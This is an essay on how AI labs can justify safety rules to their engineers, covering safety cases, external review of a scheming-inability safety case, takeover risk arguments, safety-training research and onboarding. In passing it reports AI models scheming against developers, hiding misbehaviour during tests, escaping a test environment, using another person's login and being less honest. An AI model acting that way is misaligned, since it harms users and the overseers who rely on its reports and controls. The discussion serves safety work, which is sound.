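A test result doesn't show that a product is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links a main claim to smaller claims, and each of those to evidence. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough for 2,000 runs a day on users' own projects. The smaller claims and their evidence could be:

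- The agent rarely destroys data without permission. Evidence: no events in 3,000 runs.
- The tests resemble real work. Evidence: a comparison of the test tasks with a random sample of users' requests.
- The agent doesn't behave better because it recognises a test. Evidence: a comparison of its conduct in tests with logs of its real work inside the company.
- Users can recover what it deletes. Evidence: a drill in which engineers restored deleted files.

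The argument is the reasoning for why these claims are enough. If the first three hold, the agent will probably destroy data at most twice a day, and if the fourth holds, the user can get the data back. An engineer who isn't convinced can point to the claim or the step in the argument that fails. Without the second claim, for instance, the lab can learn very little about its users from the 3,000 runs.

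In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain that AI safety cases often depart from established practice. One published example gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but omits the argument that should connect the evidence to the claim.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In industries like that one, engineers start a safety case during design and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly focus on the decision to release a finished model. According to Feakins and colleagues, developers use them to argue that a system is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one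 part of the case for its safety. AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, but that justification fails if researchers leave out the practices behind that success.

Feakins and colleagues grant that the AI work includes rigorous testing, and that many of the older industries' quantitative methods may not suit AI. They don't show that a fuller safety case would have prevented any particular AI failure. But their complaint applies to the example above, which includes nothing about why an agent would delete a file it wasn't sure about. Perhaps training rewarded it for finishing tasks but never for stopping to ask. The engineers who trained it would know, and a safety case that covered training would give the lab a reason to ask them.

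Outsiders can find gaps in a safety case that its writers miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

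The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure, but found that it lacked a definition of "severe harm" and a description of the behaviour that would make it invalid, the first and last steps of the procedure above. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. One of their main examples was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, without any stealth. Their other main example, a trading firm's loss of more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

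A lab can also publish the objections it hasn't answered. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for an imaginary robot maker that wants to use a coding agent. It lists 18 objections, with the status and seriousness of each. One is that the agent might act faster than its overseers can respond, and another is that nobody has justified the main claim's target of 1 in 10,000. The exercise ends with a decision to fund better controls and more evidence before considering deployment. An engineer who finds their own objection on such a list at least knows that the lab has understood it.

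### Risks without precedent

The procedure is hard to apply to existential risk, because nobody can run a test in which humanity might die out. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues sort claims by how well people can check them. People can test some systems directly. Others, such as coding agents, exist but do too many things in too many places for anyone to test fully. A system that nobody has built yet may resemble earlier ones, so people can reason from those. An AI far more capable than humanity would have no real predecessor, so claims about it rest on analogy and theory.

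A lab could give its engineers the same information with three labels:

- **Measured:** the agent destroyed no data in 3,000 test runs.
- **Extrapolated:** the next version will work for days at a time, so it will probably overstep more often.
- **Argued:** an agent far more capable than its overseers would be able to evade their controls.

An engineer can reject the third statement without doubting the first. The labels also make it harder for a lab to pass off one kind of support as another, for example by quoting the 87% from the o3 experiment as though it measured the chance of an AI takeover. A claim labeled "argued" can still be likely, because some true claims about unbuilt systems can only be supported by argument until somebody builds one.

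A severe risk usually involves several claims, and some are easier to test than others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if people built it with current techniques. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues split up this argument, and the right-hand columns below show how the labels apply to it.

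| Claim | What people can test now | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Current techniques can produce superintelligence | How fast models improve with more computing power and data | That the improvement continues that far |
| Its goals would not protect human survival | Whether training teaches models to act against their developers' wishes, as in the o3 experiment | That this persists in far more capable systems and becomes lethal |
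| It would overpower human control | Whether today's agents can get out of a closed test environment | That no future safeguard would hold |
| The first lethal failure would be final, and would come without warning | Whether models hide bad behaviour during tests | That a hostile system would hide until it was sure to win |

The conclusion follows only if all four claims are true, so engineers can work out which ones they disagree about. Suppose one engineer gives the claims probabilities of 80%, 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives 8%. A colleague who gives the third claim 90% but agrees on the rest gets 18%. These numbers are opinions, and they leave out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing weaker systems. But the two engineers now know to discuss whether safeguards would hold.

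Engineers may read the same evidence differently. An OpenAI agent recently got out of its test environment, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues think this looks more like a security engineering problem than a conceptually new one. An engineer who agrees will want better-built test environments, while a more worried one will point out that the agent was much less capable than the systems the argument is about.

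For unprecedented systems, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as deploying a system gradually. Gradual deployment makes sense if early failures are small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would not be, because the system would behave well until it no longer had to. A lab that relies on gradual deployment should therefore tell its engineers which warning signs it expects first, and why it thinks they would appear in time.

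## Choosing who makes the case to engineers

Engineers judge a safety claim partly by who makes it, such as a colleague who fixed their test environment or a stranger whose email delayed their launch. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from university laboratories, where scientists handle dangerous materials and have the power to ignore the people in charge of safety.

### Two groups of specialists with the same rule

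In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) followed two groups of safety specialists at an American research university. Biosafety officers dealt with viruses, toxins and other biological materials, and health physicists dealt with radioactive ones. The groups had similar qualifications and the same formal authority. They also shared 71 laboratories, so the same scientists worked with both.

The biosafety officers did only the expert work. They reviewed experiments, assigned risk levels, and visited once a year to train and inspect. Contractors and the labs handled waste, supplies and spills. The health physicists did both the expert work and these chores, and the chores took them into each lab at least once every two weeks.

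During the study, the university set up a management system that let scientists take complaints to managers. Of the 13 complaints scientists raised about the biosafety officers' advice, 11 reached managers, while none of the seven about the health physicists did. The managers made the biosafety officers write down their advice as standard procedures, handed much of the officers' work to the academic departments, and gave one task, the disposal of contaminated needles, to the health physicists.

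Health physicists and biosafety officers both insisted that lab doors stay shut, and scientists hated it. One estimated that it would mean getting up about 40 times a day. When a health physicist found a door open, the whole room complained to him. He listened, agreed that the rule was a nuisance, and said it still stood. Over the next two days he kept looking in and waving. His sympathy was believable because he had to get his own equipment through the same doors. The biosafety officers told labs off about their doors at the annual inspection and didn't hear the grumbling that followed. When the complaints reached the managers, somebody asked which regulation required the rule. None did, and the university changed the policy and replaced the signs.

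Huising argues that doing chores gave the health physicists knowledge and goodwill that expertise alone could not. They learned which labs were rushing to publish, and so likely to make mistakes, and who had slept through the training. They did favours, such as lending a professor their own lab space, and the scientists who owed them were readier to cooperate. They could also correct people on the spot and in private. One health physicist found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin and heard out a long complaint about the training. He then had the lab fix its mistake and arranged for its members to be retrained within a week.

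The biosafety officers knew the science well and read the journals. But when a student asked one of them where to put a needle that was both bloody and radioactive, a common problem in that lab, the officer gave the wrong answer. Researchers may prefer to hear about AI risk from technical people, but someone who understands the risk technically may still not know what a team does day to day.

At an AI lab, the chores might be repairing a test environment that keeps crashing, sorting through a monitor's false alarms, or staying up with the team on launch night. Specialists may feel this work is beneath them, but one of the health physicists, who had a doctorate in nuclear medicine, lay under a lab bench to check a sink trap.

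AI labs have good reasons not to copy the health physicists in everything. Huising counted complaints, not accidents, and the university's earlier records show no difference in accidents between the two groups. Somebody with a Geiger counter also came by every fortnight, so it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation was voluntary, and the complaints can't show whether scientists shut their doors when no visit was due.

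A more serious worry is that a popular specialist can protect a bad rule. In one complaint about the health physicists, someone asked why the doors had to be shut if the radioactive material was already locked in a fridge. This reasonable question never reached anyone who might have changed the rule. The unpopular biosafety officers had to defend their version of the rule and couldn't. The health physicists also liked to fix problems without leaving a record, but an AI lab needs those records. If a specialist quietly helps one team with an agent that used somebody else's login, the other teams don't find out that their agents might do the same. The specialist can log the fault without naming the engineer.

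### Advice without its reasons

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes another problem at the same university. The university hired a coordinator for each department to oversee safety in the labs, but the specialists wouldn't explain their advice to them. When one coordinator asked how much space a corridor needed to count as clear, the specialist replied that it depended on the corridor. Scientists kept asking the coordinators questions, and an administrator observed that the coordinators lost face every time they couldn't answer.

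The coordinators then discovered that scientists were pouring chemical waste down the sink because they believed something in the basement would purify it. This had been true in one old building, where the specialists had let scientists pour away more than usual but hadn't told them why. When those scientists moved to other buildings, they kept the habit and taught it to younger colleagues.

No specialist could tell the coordinators everything they needed to know, so they pieced it together from scientists, building plans and the department that ran the plumbing. Then they had a sticker put above the sinks listing 11 categories of substances that anyone could pour away. The specialists objected that no single list could be right for every lab. The coordinators agreed, but they thought a simple rule that people understood would produce better results than a perfect one that only the specialists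 knew.

Suppose a specialist lets one team's coding agent delete files without asking because that team's system backs up everything. An engineer who hears only "you can switch off the approval step" may switch it off again after moving to a team with no backups. Whoever presents a rule, or an exception to one, has to know the reason for it and explain it.

### Close to the team but not part of it

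Specialists who work closely with a team may start to see things its way. DiBenigno (2016), in *Warriors versus experts*, spent 30 months studying a conflict between commanders and mental health providers in the US Army. Commanders wanted units ready to fight, and providers wanted soldiers to recover. The providers could recommend that a soldier sit out an exercise, but they had no authority over the commander, who made the decision.

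MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?* compares four Army clinics, each serving one brigade. In two of them, providers weren't assigned to particular units, and commanders followed 18% of their recommendations. In the other two, each provider dealt with specific units but still worked in the clinic among other providers, and commanders followed 90% of their recommendations.

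DiBenigno also looked at providers fully embedded in a brigade. According to the Yale Daily News, they got to know the commanders well but were at high risk of losing sight of their own goals, because no colleagues around them shared those goals. In the successful arrangement, which DiBenigno calls "anchored personalization", the provider has a lasting personal connection with the other group and is anchored by a home group.

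The gap between 18% and 90% is large, but it comes from only four clinics, and the providers who knew the commanders made different recommendations. In one of the less successful brigades, a soldier who needed watching around the clock had to sleep on a cot at the unit's front desk. In one of the successful ones, a soldier in the same position slept at a sergeant's house, which was clearly better for everyone. But a specialist could also reach 90% by recommending only what the team already wanted to do. If its specialists' acceptance rate rises sharply, a lab should have someone from outside the team read the recommendations.

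Timing matters too. In *Rapid Relationality*, DiBenigno (2020) traced the relationships of 56 pairs of commanders and providers. Providers who gained influence did so before a big conflict or a run of small ones, and they had to be quick because nobody could predict when a conflict would come. Some providers had fewer or slower ways of winning commanders over because of personal characteristics such as gender. A lab that leaves specialists to win engineers over on their own will therefore make the job harder for some of them than for others. It could instead introduce the specialist formally when a project starts, so that the first meeting isn't about a cancelled launch.

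Relationships also take time, and providers with too many patients largely failed to gain influence. If a safety specialist spent one day every two weeks with each team, about as often as the health physicists visited their labs, ten teams would fill the specialist's schedule and leave no days for running tests.

Computer security has faced a similar problem for years. Haney and Lutters (2018), in *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, interviewed 28 people whose work is to persuade others to adopt security practices. These advocates said they had to earn trust first. They addressed fear by being honest about the risk while showing people that they could do something about it, and confusion by finding common ground and giving practical recommendations. For boredom, they used incentives and livelier communication. These are the advocates' own accounts of what works, so they are weaker evidence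 than a study that observed both advocates and their audiences. Still, the interviews suggest that many safety talks would improve if speakers who warn that a model could help somebody attack a hospital also told engineers which logs to check and whom to call.

### Five minutes a day

A good relationship won't save a rule that wastes people's time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that computer users who ignore security advice are usually being rational. Advice is worth following only if

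cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Herley applies this to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Suppose 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and each victim spends 10 hours sorting it out. That averages about 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so following the advice takes about 164 times as much time as phishing does, even if the advice works perfectly.

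Herley argues that security experts miss this because they talk about the harm to a victim, while users respond to the average harm. Experts also don't count the time users spend following advice, so they keep adding more of it.

Suppose an AI lab asks each engineer to spend five minutes a day reviewing what their coding agents did. Over 230 working days, that is about 19 hours per engineer. Suppose also that without the review, 2% of engineers each year would have an agent do something destructive, and each of them would spend 20 hours cleaning up. The average engineer would then lose 24 minutes a year. For an engineer who counts only their own time, the review would have to take less than about six seconds a day to be worth doing.

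The lab should count the harm to everyone else as well. The review takes about 9,600 hours a year across the company, or $1.9 million at $200 an hour. If the review prevents half of the ten incidents that would otherwise happen each year, it pays for itself only when the average incident does more than about $380,000 of damage. The engineer's own clean-up accounts for $4,000 of that, so nearly all of the justification has to come from harm to customers and other people.

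So a messenger who tells engineers that the review is for their own good is wrong, and they will probably notice. It would be more honest to say that the review takes 19 hours of their time a year and protects other people, and then to show what those incidents cost. If the lab can't show this, it should shorten the review. Software that picks out only the risky actions might cut it to 30 seconds a day, which would lower the break-even damage to about $38,000. Herley also recommends aiming advice at the people most at risk, ranking it by importance, and retiring rules that no longer help, so the lab might ask for the full review only from engineers whose agents can reach customers' data.

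Herley's argument works less well for rare disasters. Millions of people ignored password advice without apparent harm, which is good evidence that ignoring it was fairly safe. An engineer who has skipped the review for a year has much weaker evidence, as NASA did after 24 successful shuttle flights. And if the harm is human extinction, the right-hand side of the formula becomes so large that almost any rule passes, however little it reduces the risk. Engineers are right to be suspicious of an argument that would justify every delay. The lab still has to show that this step reduces the risk, and that engineers couldn't reduce it more by spending the same hours on something else.

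### The experience of responsible-AI staff

Technology companies have employed people to make this kind of case for years, usually under the name of AI ethics or responsible AI. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on such workers' accounts, describes companies that talked about ethics without fully putting it into practice. The workers had little formal power in organisations that put products first, so they relied on personal influence and charisma. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" and reports that the role often put them at high personal risk, perhaps especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

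More recent work suggests the problem persists. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) drew on 25 interviews with product managers and a survey of more than 300 people in similar roles. The product managers saw themselves only as "guardrails" on ethical questions about generative AI, although outsiders often portray them as the gatekeepers who make the critical decisions. If engineers see themselves the same way, everyone on a team might assume that stopping a bad launch is somebody else's job. The study concludes that ethical policies become established in product teams only with commitment from higher up. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, found progress but also limited training, uneven support from employers, and a shortage of help that fits people's daily work.

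These studies cover the technology industry in general, and safety researchers at a leading AI lab may have more prestige and leverage than an ethics adviser at a software company. But a lab can still make the same mistake if it hires persuasive people and gives them no means of influence besides persuasion.

### Comparing the messengers

A central safety team can apply the same standard to every product and, unlike NASA's local safety offices, doesn't depend on the projects it checks for its budget. But it can easily become like the biosafety officers, who were experts and right about many things but didn't know what the work was like. It may even benefit from that distance. *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, a study of 12 Italian hospitals, found that specialists such as quality managers could gain lasting influence either by sharing what they knew and linking different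 groups, or by keeping their knowledge opaque and acting as niche consultants. A safety team that kept its knowledge opaque might keep its place in the company, but engineers would follow its rules without understanding the reasons for them.

Specialists placed in product teams see problems early and know which rules people are quietly ignoring. They fail when they adopt the team's priorities, which can happen without any dishonesty. For example, a specialist who has sat with a launch team for a year may get an unclear test result a week before release. The specialist knows how hard everyone has worked and has come to believe some of the team's arguments that the test is too strict. The specialist reports the result as "minor", though a colleague from another team might have called it a reason to wait.

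A lab might get most of the benefit with less of this risk by following the example of the Army's successful clinics. It would assign each specialist to a few teams for the long term, but the specialist would sit with the central safety team, which would also decide their pay and promotion. This is less efficient because specialists can't easily cover for one another. It may also help if the central team discusses unclear results before anyone reports them.

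Respected engineers have an advantage over both kinds of specialist, since their colleagues already trust their judgment about models. *Leadership Influence in Times of Change* (Pallotti, Mascia and Mühlemann, 2025) distinguishes two roles among the informal leaders on whom organisational change often depends: domain experts, and boundary spanners, who connect separate groups. A lab might want one of each, perhaps someone who can explain why a cyberattack test works and someone engineers in several teams already ask for advice.

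However, these engineers have other work, including their own launches, and may not know the safety research well. If the lab hands them a script, they will lose the respect that made them useful, especially among colleagues who think it understates the danger. The lab would do better to ask a respected sceptic to try to break the test and report the results, good or bad. Engineers would have good reason to believe a favourable report from that person, and the lab would learn from an unfavourable one that its test needs work.

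Executives are usually the wrong people to explain safety risks to engineers, such as how an agent might delete a database. They are rarely around when an engineer has a question, and engineers know that executives have to promote the company. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which software engineers put quality and safety first while business managers put revenue first. An engineer who thinks the risk is hype may take a chief executive's warning as marketing, and one who thinks the risk is understated may take it as an excuse to carry on.

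But only executives can say what the company will give up. When an engineer asks whether the lab would hold back a model that failed its test, a specialist or a respected colleague can only guess. The executive who controls the launch date can answer, and do so in writing.

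## Teaching the rationale to new staff

New engineers haven't heard the executives' promises, the specialists' explanations or the arguments about past launches. At a fast-growing lab they can soon outnumber everyone else, so a lab that persuades all its current engineers could find within a year that most of its engineers have never heard its reasoning. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the year or so that the engineer Calvin French-Owen worked there, and that by the end French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of the staff.

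### What is known about the labs

Very little is publicly known about how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI teach new engineers the reasons for their safety rules. None of them appears to have published what the teaching covers, how long it takes, or whether anyone checks what the engineers learned.

The closest thing to documentation of this teaching comes from Anthropic, which said in May 2024 that it gave all employees its reports on dangerous-capability tests and quarterly updates on planned safeguards. That shows what staff could read, but not whether new staff read it or found it convincing.

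In a May 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nick Joseph, who led the first and largest stage of training for Anthropic's models, recalled how he learned the work. When Anthropic was just starting, he learned to spread a model's training across many chips by watching Tom Brown, one of the founders, write the code in an eight-hour session. Joseph thinks watching someone work teaches small things that nobody would mention if you asked for advice, such as when to use a particular debugging tool. However, his account is about learning engineering and doesn't show whether the same method teaches staff why a safety rule exists.

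French-Owen remembers OpenAI as less orderly. Gizmodo reports that French-Owen asked on arrival about the plan for the next quarter and heard that there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission. Hardly anyone used email, so decisions, debates and technical documentation went through fast-moving chat threads. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* quotes French-Owen as saying that teams differed a lot in culture and that "there's no single OpenAI experience". New engineers at such a company probably learn the safety rationale from whichever team they join, and they are unlikely to see explanations of rules posted in chat threads before they started.

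Even recollections of this kind are hard to find for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Any of the five labs may run an excellent course without mentioning it publicly, so outsiders can't tell which one teaches the rationale best.

### What safety training achieves elsewhere

Researchers have studied safety training much more closely in other workplaces than in AI labs. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies covering 20,991 people and sorted the training by how much learners had to do. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging methods, and hands-on practice and copying a skilled person were the most. The more engaging the training was, the more people learned and the fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries they had. Even the least engaging methods improved how people behaved at work.

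These studies were quasi-experimental, which generally means that people weren't randomly assigned to the training. A manager who pays for hands-on training may also buy better equipment, so a drop in accidents could be due to the equipment. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) included only randomised trials and found 22. It found strong evidence that training changes behaviour, but not enough that it reduces injuries or illness. Only seven of the trials compared more engaging training with less engaging training, so the case for hands-on methods rests mostly on the weaker, quasi-experimental studies.

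A newer review, *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025), pooled 157 studies. The effect of training on learning was 1.18 standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average trained person ahead of about 88% of untrained people. The effect on using the training at work was about half as large, at 0.61, and the effect on safety itself, including accidents and health, was only 0.26.

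Bisbey and colleagues also found that training meant to protect people outside the workforce generally had weaker effects. This is a problem for AI labs, whose rules mostly protect customers and strangers.

*The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes* (2022), which combined 100 samples, found that training had its largest effect on safety knowledge (0.87) and its smallest on safety participation (0.25), which is what people do for safety beyond what the rules require. Training therefore seems to have the least effect on the behaviour that a lab can't supervise.

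Most office workers know training as an online course. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. New employees there must take an online security course within a few weeks of joining and repeat it every year. The organisation also sends fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Over eight months in 2023, it sent ten different emails to more than 19,500 employees, randomly divided into five groups. After a click, four groups got different kinds of lesson and the fifth got only an error page.

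Employees in the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the untrained group. Which email they received made far more difference. In the untrained group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy.

How recently people had taken the annual course made no detectable difference to whether they clicked. Nearly everyone had taken it at some point, so the result would look the same if the course's benefits lasted for years. But earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that the benefits of security training fade within months, so the course more likely did little.

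One reason for the poor results is that people ignored the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one but didn't finish. This may only show that careful people finish lessons and also avoid suspicious links. Among people who got a page of plain advice, each extra lesson completed was associated with about 19% higher odds of clicking, and the advice is unlikely to have caused that increase.

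A web page that appears after a mistake is very different from a month of teaching, and most hospital staff aren't engineers. Still, a lab that relies on an online course has little reason to expect better results.

### A first month

None of these studies tested a programme for AI engineers, so the one below is a proposal. It takes about 16 hours over the first month, and newcomers spend nearly all of that time on active tasks.

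In their first week, new engineers get the records of a real incident, preferably one of the lab's own, and work out what happened before they see the official explanation. At OpenAI, this could be the long-running model's failures during internal use. They write a threat model, say which safeguard would have prevented the incident, and compare their answer with the rule the lab adopted. Engineers who have traced a harm through the logs can see for themselves why a safeguard is needed, and they may notice that the rule doesn't address the cause.

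Using a real incident won't necessarily make the lesson stick, since Ho and colleagues found no consistent advantage in phishing lessons built around the email a person had clicked on. The lab should also include a warning that turned out to be false. Otherwise newcomers will believe every warning is justified until they meet their first false one.

In the second week, each newcomer spends a day running a safety test with an experienced colleague, much as Joseph learned from Brown. They use an older model that the lab already knows can break into a test network, but only when a skilled tester runs it. Suppose the newcomer fails in all 20 attempts. The colleague then changes the instructions, gives the model better tools and succeeds in 6 of 20.

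When discussing Anthropic's safety policy, Joseph worried most that testers might miss some of what a model could do, and quoted the saying "no negative result is final". Engineers are more likely to remember that saying if they have just recorded a zero for a dangerous model than if they see it on a slide. They are also more likely to keep trying the next time a score comes out low.

In the third week, new staff debate a past release decision. Using only the evidence available at the time, they argue first for releasing the model and then for holding it back. OpenAI's decision on Astra would suit this exercise well because the model was both more capable and less honest than its predecessor. Afterwards, someone who took part in the real decision explains what settled it.

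Arguing both sides of a case makes it harder for engineers to dismiss colleagues who want a delay as hysterical, or those who want a launch as reckless. It also gives them practice in noticing whether they are being asked to prove that a launch is safe or that it is unsafe, which Robert Lund failed to do the night before the Challenger launch. Some of the cases should be decisions that the lab now regrets. If management was right in every case, engineers will suspect that someone chose the cases to flatter it.

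On the first day, the lab should explain how to raise concerns, because a newcomer may see something worrying on the second day. Newcomers should learn whom to write to, how soon that person must answer, what to do if the answer is unsatisfactory, and how to report something anonymously, as Anthropic's staff can. By the end of the month, every newcomer should have sent in one real doubt about a rule and received a written reply.

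Joseph said that the right response to a harmful project at Anthropic would be to write up the case against it and send it to the person responsible. An early employee knows who that is, but a new engineer in a company of thousands probably doesn't. Writing one low-stakes objection shows newcomers where to send a serious one and whether anyone replies. Many of these objections will be trivial, but the lab will also hear from people who haven't yet got used to its faults.

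The programme is expensive. If 1,000 newcomers a year each spend 16 hours on it, and an experienced engineer spends 8 hours with each of them, it takes 24,000 hours a year, which costs $4.8 million at $200 an hour. Having experienced engineers meet two newcomers at a time would save $800,000.

The lab can also be selective about what it teaches this way. *The Dread Factor* (Burke, 2011) found that highly engaging training had a clear advantage when the hazard was severe and less of an advantage when it wasn't. A lab might therefore use the full programme for tests of dangerous capabilities and for the permissions it gives AI agents, and explain its minor rules by email.

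### Testing the programme

A lab that hires hundreds of engineers a year can test whether the programme works by randomly assigning each newcomer to it or to the usual onboarding. Everyone should still learn how to raise a concern, and the comparison group can do the rest of the programme later.

After three months, both groups answer questions about cases they haven't seen. For example, the rule might be that a coding agent must ask before it deletes files, unless the team can restore everything. One team backs up its system every night, and its agent works on files people created that day. May the team switch off the approval step? It may not, because last night's backup doesn't contain today's files. An engineer who remembers only that "teams with backups are exempt" will get it wrong.

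The right answer in some of the cases should be yes, because otherwise a newcomer who had learned only to say no would get full marks. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which group each answer came from.

The number of people the lab needs depends on how big an improvement it wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that apply the rule correctly, the number per group is roughly

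*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, at which a programme with no effect would seem to have one in only 1 trial out of 20. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real improvement of the chosen size four times out of five. For a rise from 60% to 75%, the formula gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

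So the lab needs about 150 people in each group, or 300 in all. If a fifth of participants are likely to leave or not answer the questions, it should start with 375. A company growing as fast as OpenAI did while French-Owen worked there would hire that many people in a little over two months, though not all of them would be engineers.

Small improvements are much harder to detect. To detect a rise from 60% to 62%, the lab would need about 9,300 people in each group, more engineers than any lab is likely to hire in a year. If a trial of 300 people finds no difference, the programme probably doesn't produce a large improvement, but it could still produce a small one like that in the phishing study.

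The lab should compare everyone it assigned to the programme, including people who skipped half the sessions, with everyone it didn't assign. If it counted only those who finished, it couldn't tell whether the programme had made people careful or whether careful people were more likely to finish.

People in the two groups will talk at work, so some of the teaching will reach the comparison group and make the programme look less effective than it is. The lab could reduce this by assigning everyone who starts in the same week to the same group. But people who start together tend to resemble one another, so each person adds less information. With 25 people starting each week and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the lab would need 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many people, or about 330 per group. Assigning individuals at random is probably better.

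### Teaching or indoctrination

New staff are easy to persuade, whether or not the reasoning is sound, because they want to make a good impression and don't yet know who will mind an awkward question. Engineers who think the risk is exaggerated could reasonably see a month of incidents and drills as an attempt to frighten them.

Those who think the company understates the risk may instead object to the assumption that a lab with good safety rules is right to keep building. Joseph defended Anthropic by arguing that other companies wouldn't slow down if it disappeared. Newcomers should hear both that argument and the objection that a strong model from one lab pushes the others to hurry. Joseph accepted that this happens but didn't know how large the effect was.

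A lab can also get agreement without teaching anybody, by hiring only people who already agree. Its surveys will then show that nearly all staff accept the safety rationale, however weak the arguments are. But these staff are less likely to notice a flaw in the rationale, because people tend to check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion. As an invented example, suppose each sceptic has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw and each believer has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one person notices is 40% in a team of ten believers, and 76% in a team of seven believers and three sceptics.

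The best argument for a shared mission is that written rules leave a lot to the judgment of the people who apply them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Joseph, pointed out that Anthropic's policy depended on words like "unlikely" and "substantial". Joseph agreed that it relied heavily on good faith, and said that the team, Joseph included, would refuse an order to train a model in breach of the policy. A lab whose engineers thought the policy was nonsense couldn't count on that refusal. Wiblin still thought that outside bodies would eventually have to enforce such policies, and Joseph wanted both outside rules and committed staff.

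People can act in good faith without believing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Joseph liked the policy partly because it is conditional. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must take certain precautions. An engineer who is sure that no model will ever have that ability can still accept the policy, although Joseph admitted that some sceptics see no point in thinking about it. A lab can therefore ask applicants whether they would test a model as hard as they could and report what they found, without asking how likely they think extinction is.

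Joseph's change of mind was slow. When people at a charity evaluator first urged Joseph to worry about AI, they seemed crazy to Joseph. Joseph then argued with such people for several years, feeling beaten every time but never fully convinced, before deciding to work in AI. If a lab's programme turned most sceptics into believers within a month, the lab should suspect that the sceptics were giving in to pressure.

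To check for this in the trial, the lab could give both groups two memos and say that either may contain mistakes. An alarming memo would quote the 87% from the o3 experiment as though it were the rate at which released products break their promises. A reassuring memo would present 30 clean test runs as proof that an agent is safe. Newcomers who have learned to judge evidence should find both mistakes more often than the comparison group does. If they catch the mistake in the reassuring memo but miss the one in the alarming memo, the programme has taught them to take a side.

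## Building the rationale into release decisions

Engineers who can judge the evidence on a model will still want to know what the lab will do with it. With a release rule, they can work out whether the model will launch, while an essay about AI and cyberattacks might only convince them that it is dangerous. Suppose a lab won't release a model that can break into the test network until outside testers have spent 40 hours trying and failing to get past the model's safeguards. The head of deployment must have those safeguards ready by 1 March, and the head of safety decides whether they passed.

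This rule sets a target, a date and an owner. Engineers who think the danger is exaggerated at least know what they have to build and when they will be finished. Those who think the company understates the danger can watch what it does if the testers get through. The company risks almost nothing by publishing an essay, but it could lose a launch by following the rule, so the rule is better evidence that managers believe their own reasons.

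In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding "jailbreaks", ways of getting round a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company aimed to do this by 1 January 2027, had only "moderate confidence" of success, and would judge the result by comparing its findings with the outsiders'. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October. It judged the result itself, but an engineer could see what it had promised and ask to see the comparison.

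### Anthropic's if-then commitments

The goal is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company published in September 2023 as the first frontier safety framework. The original policy rested on what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments, the conditional structure that Nick Joseph liked. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, it required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

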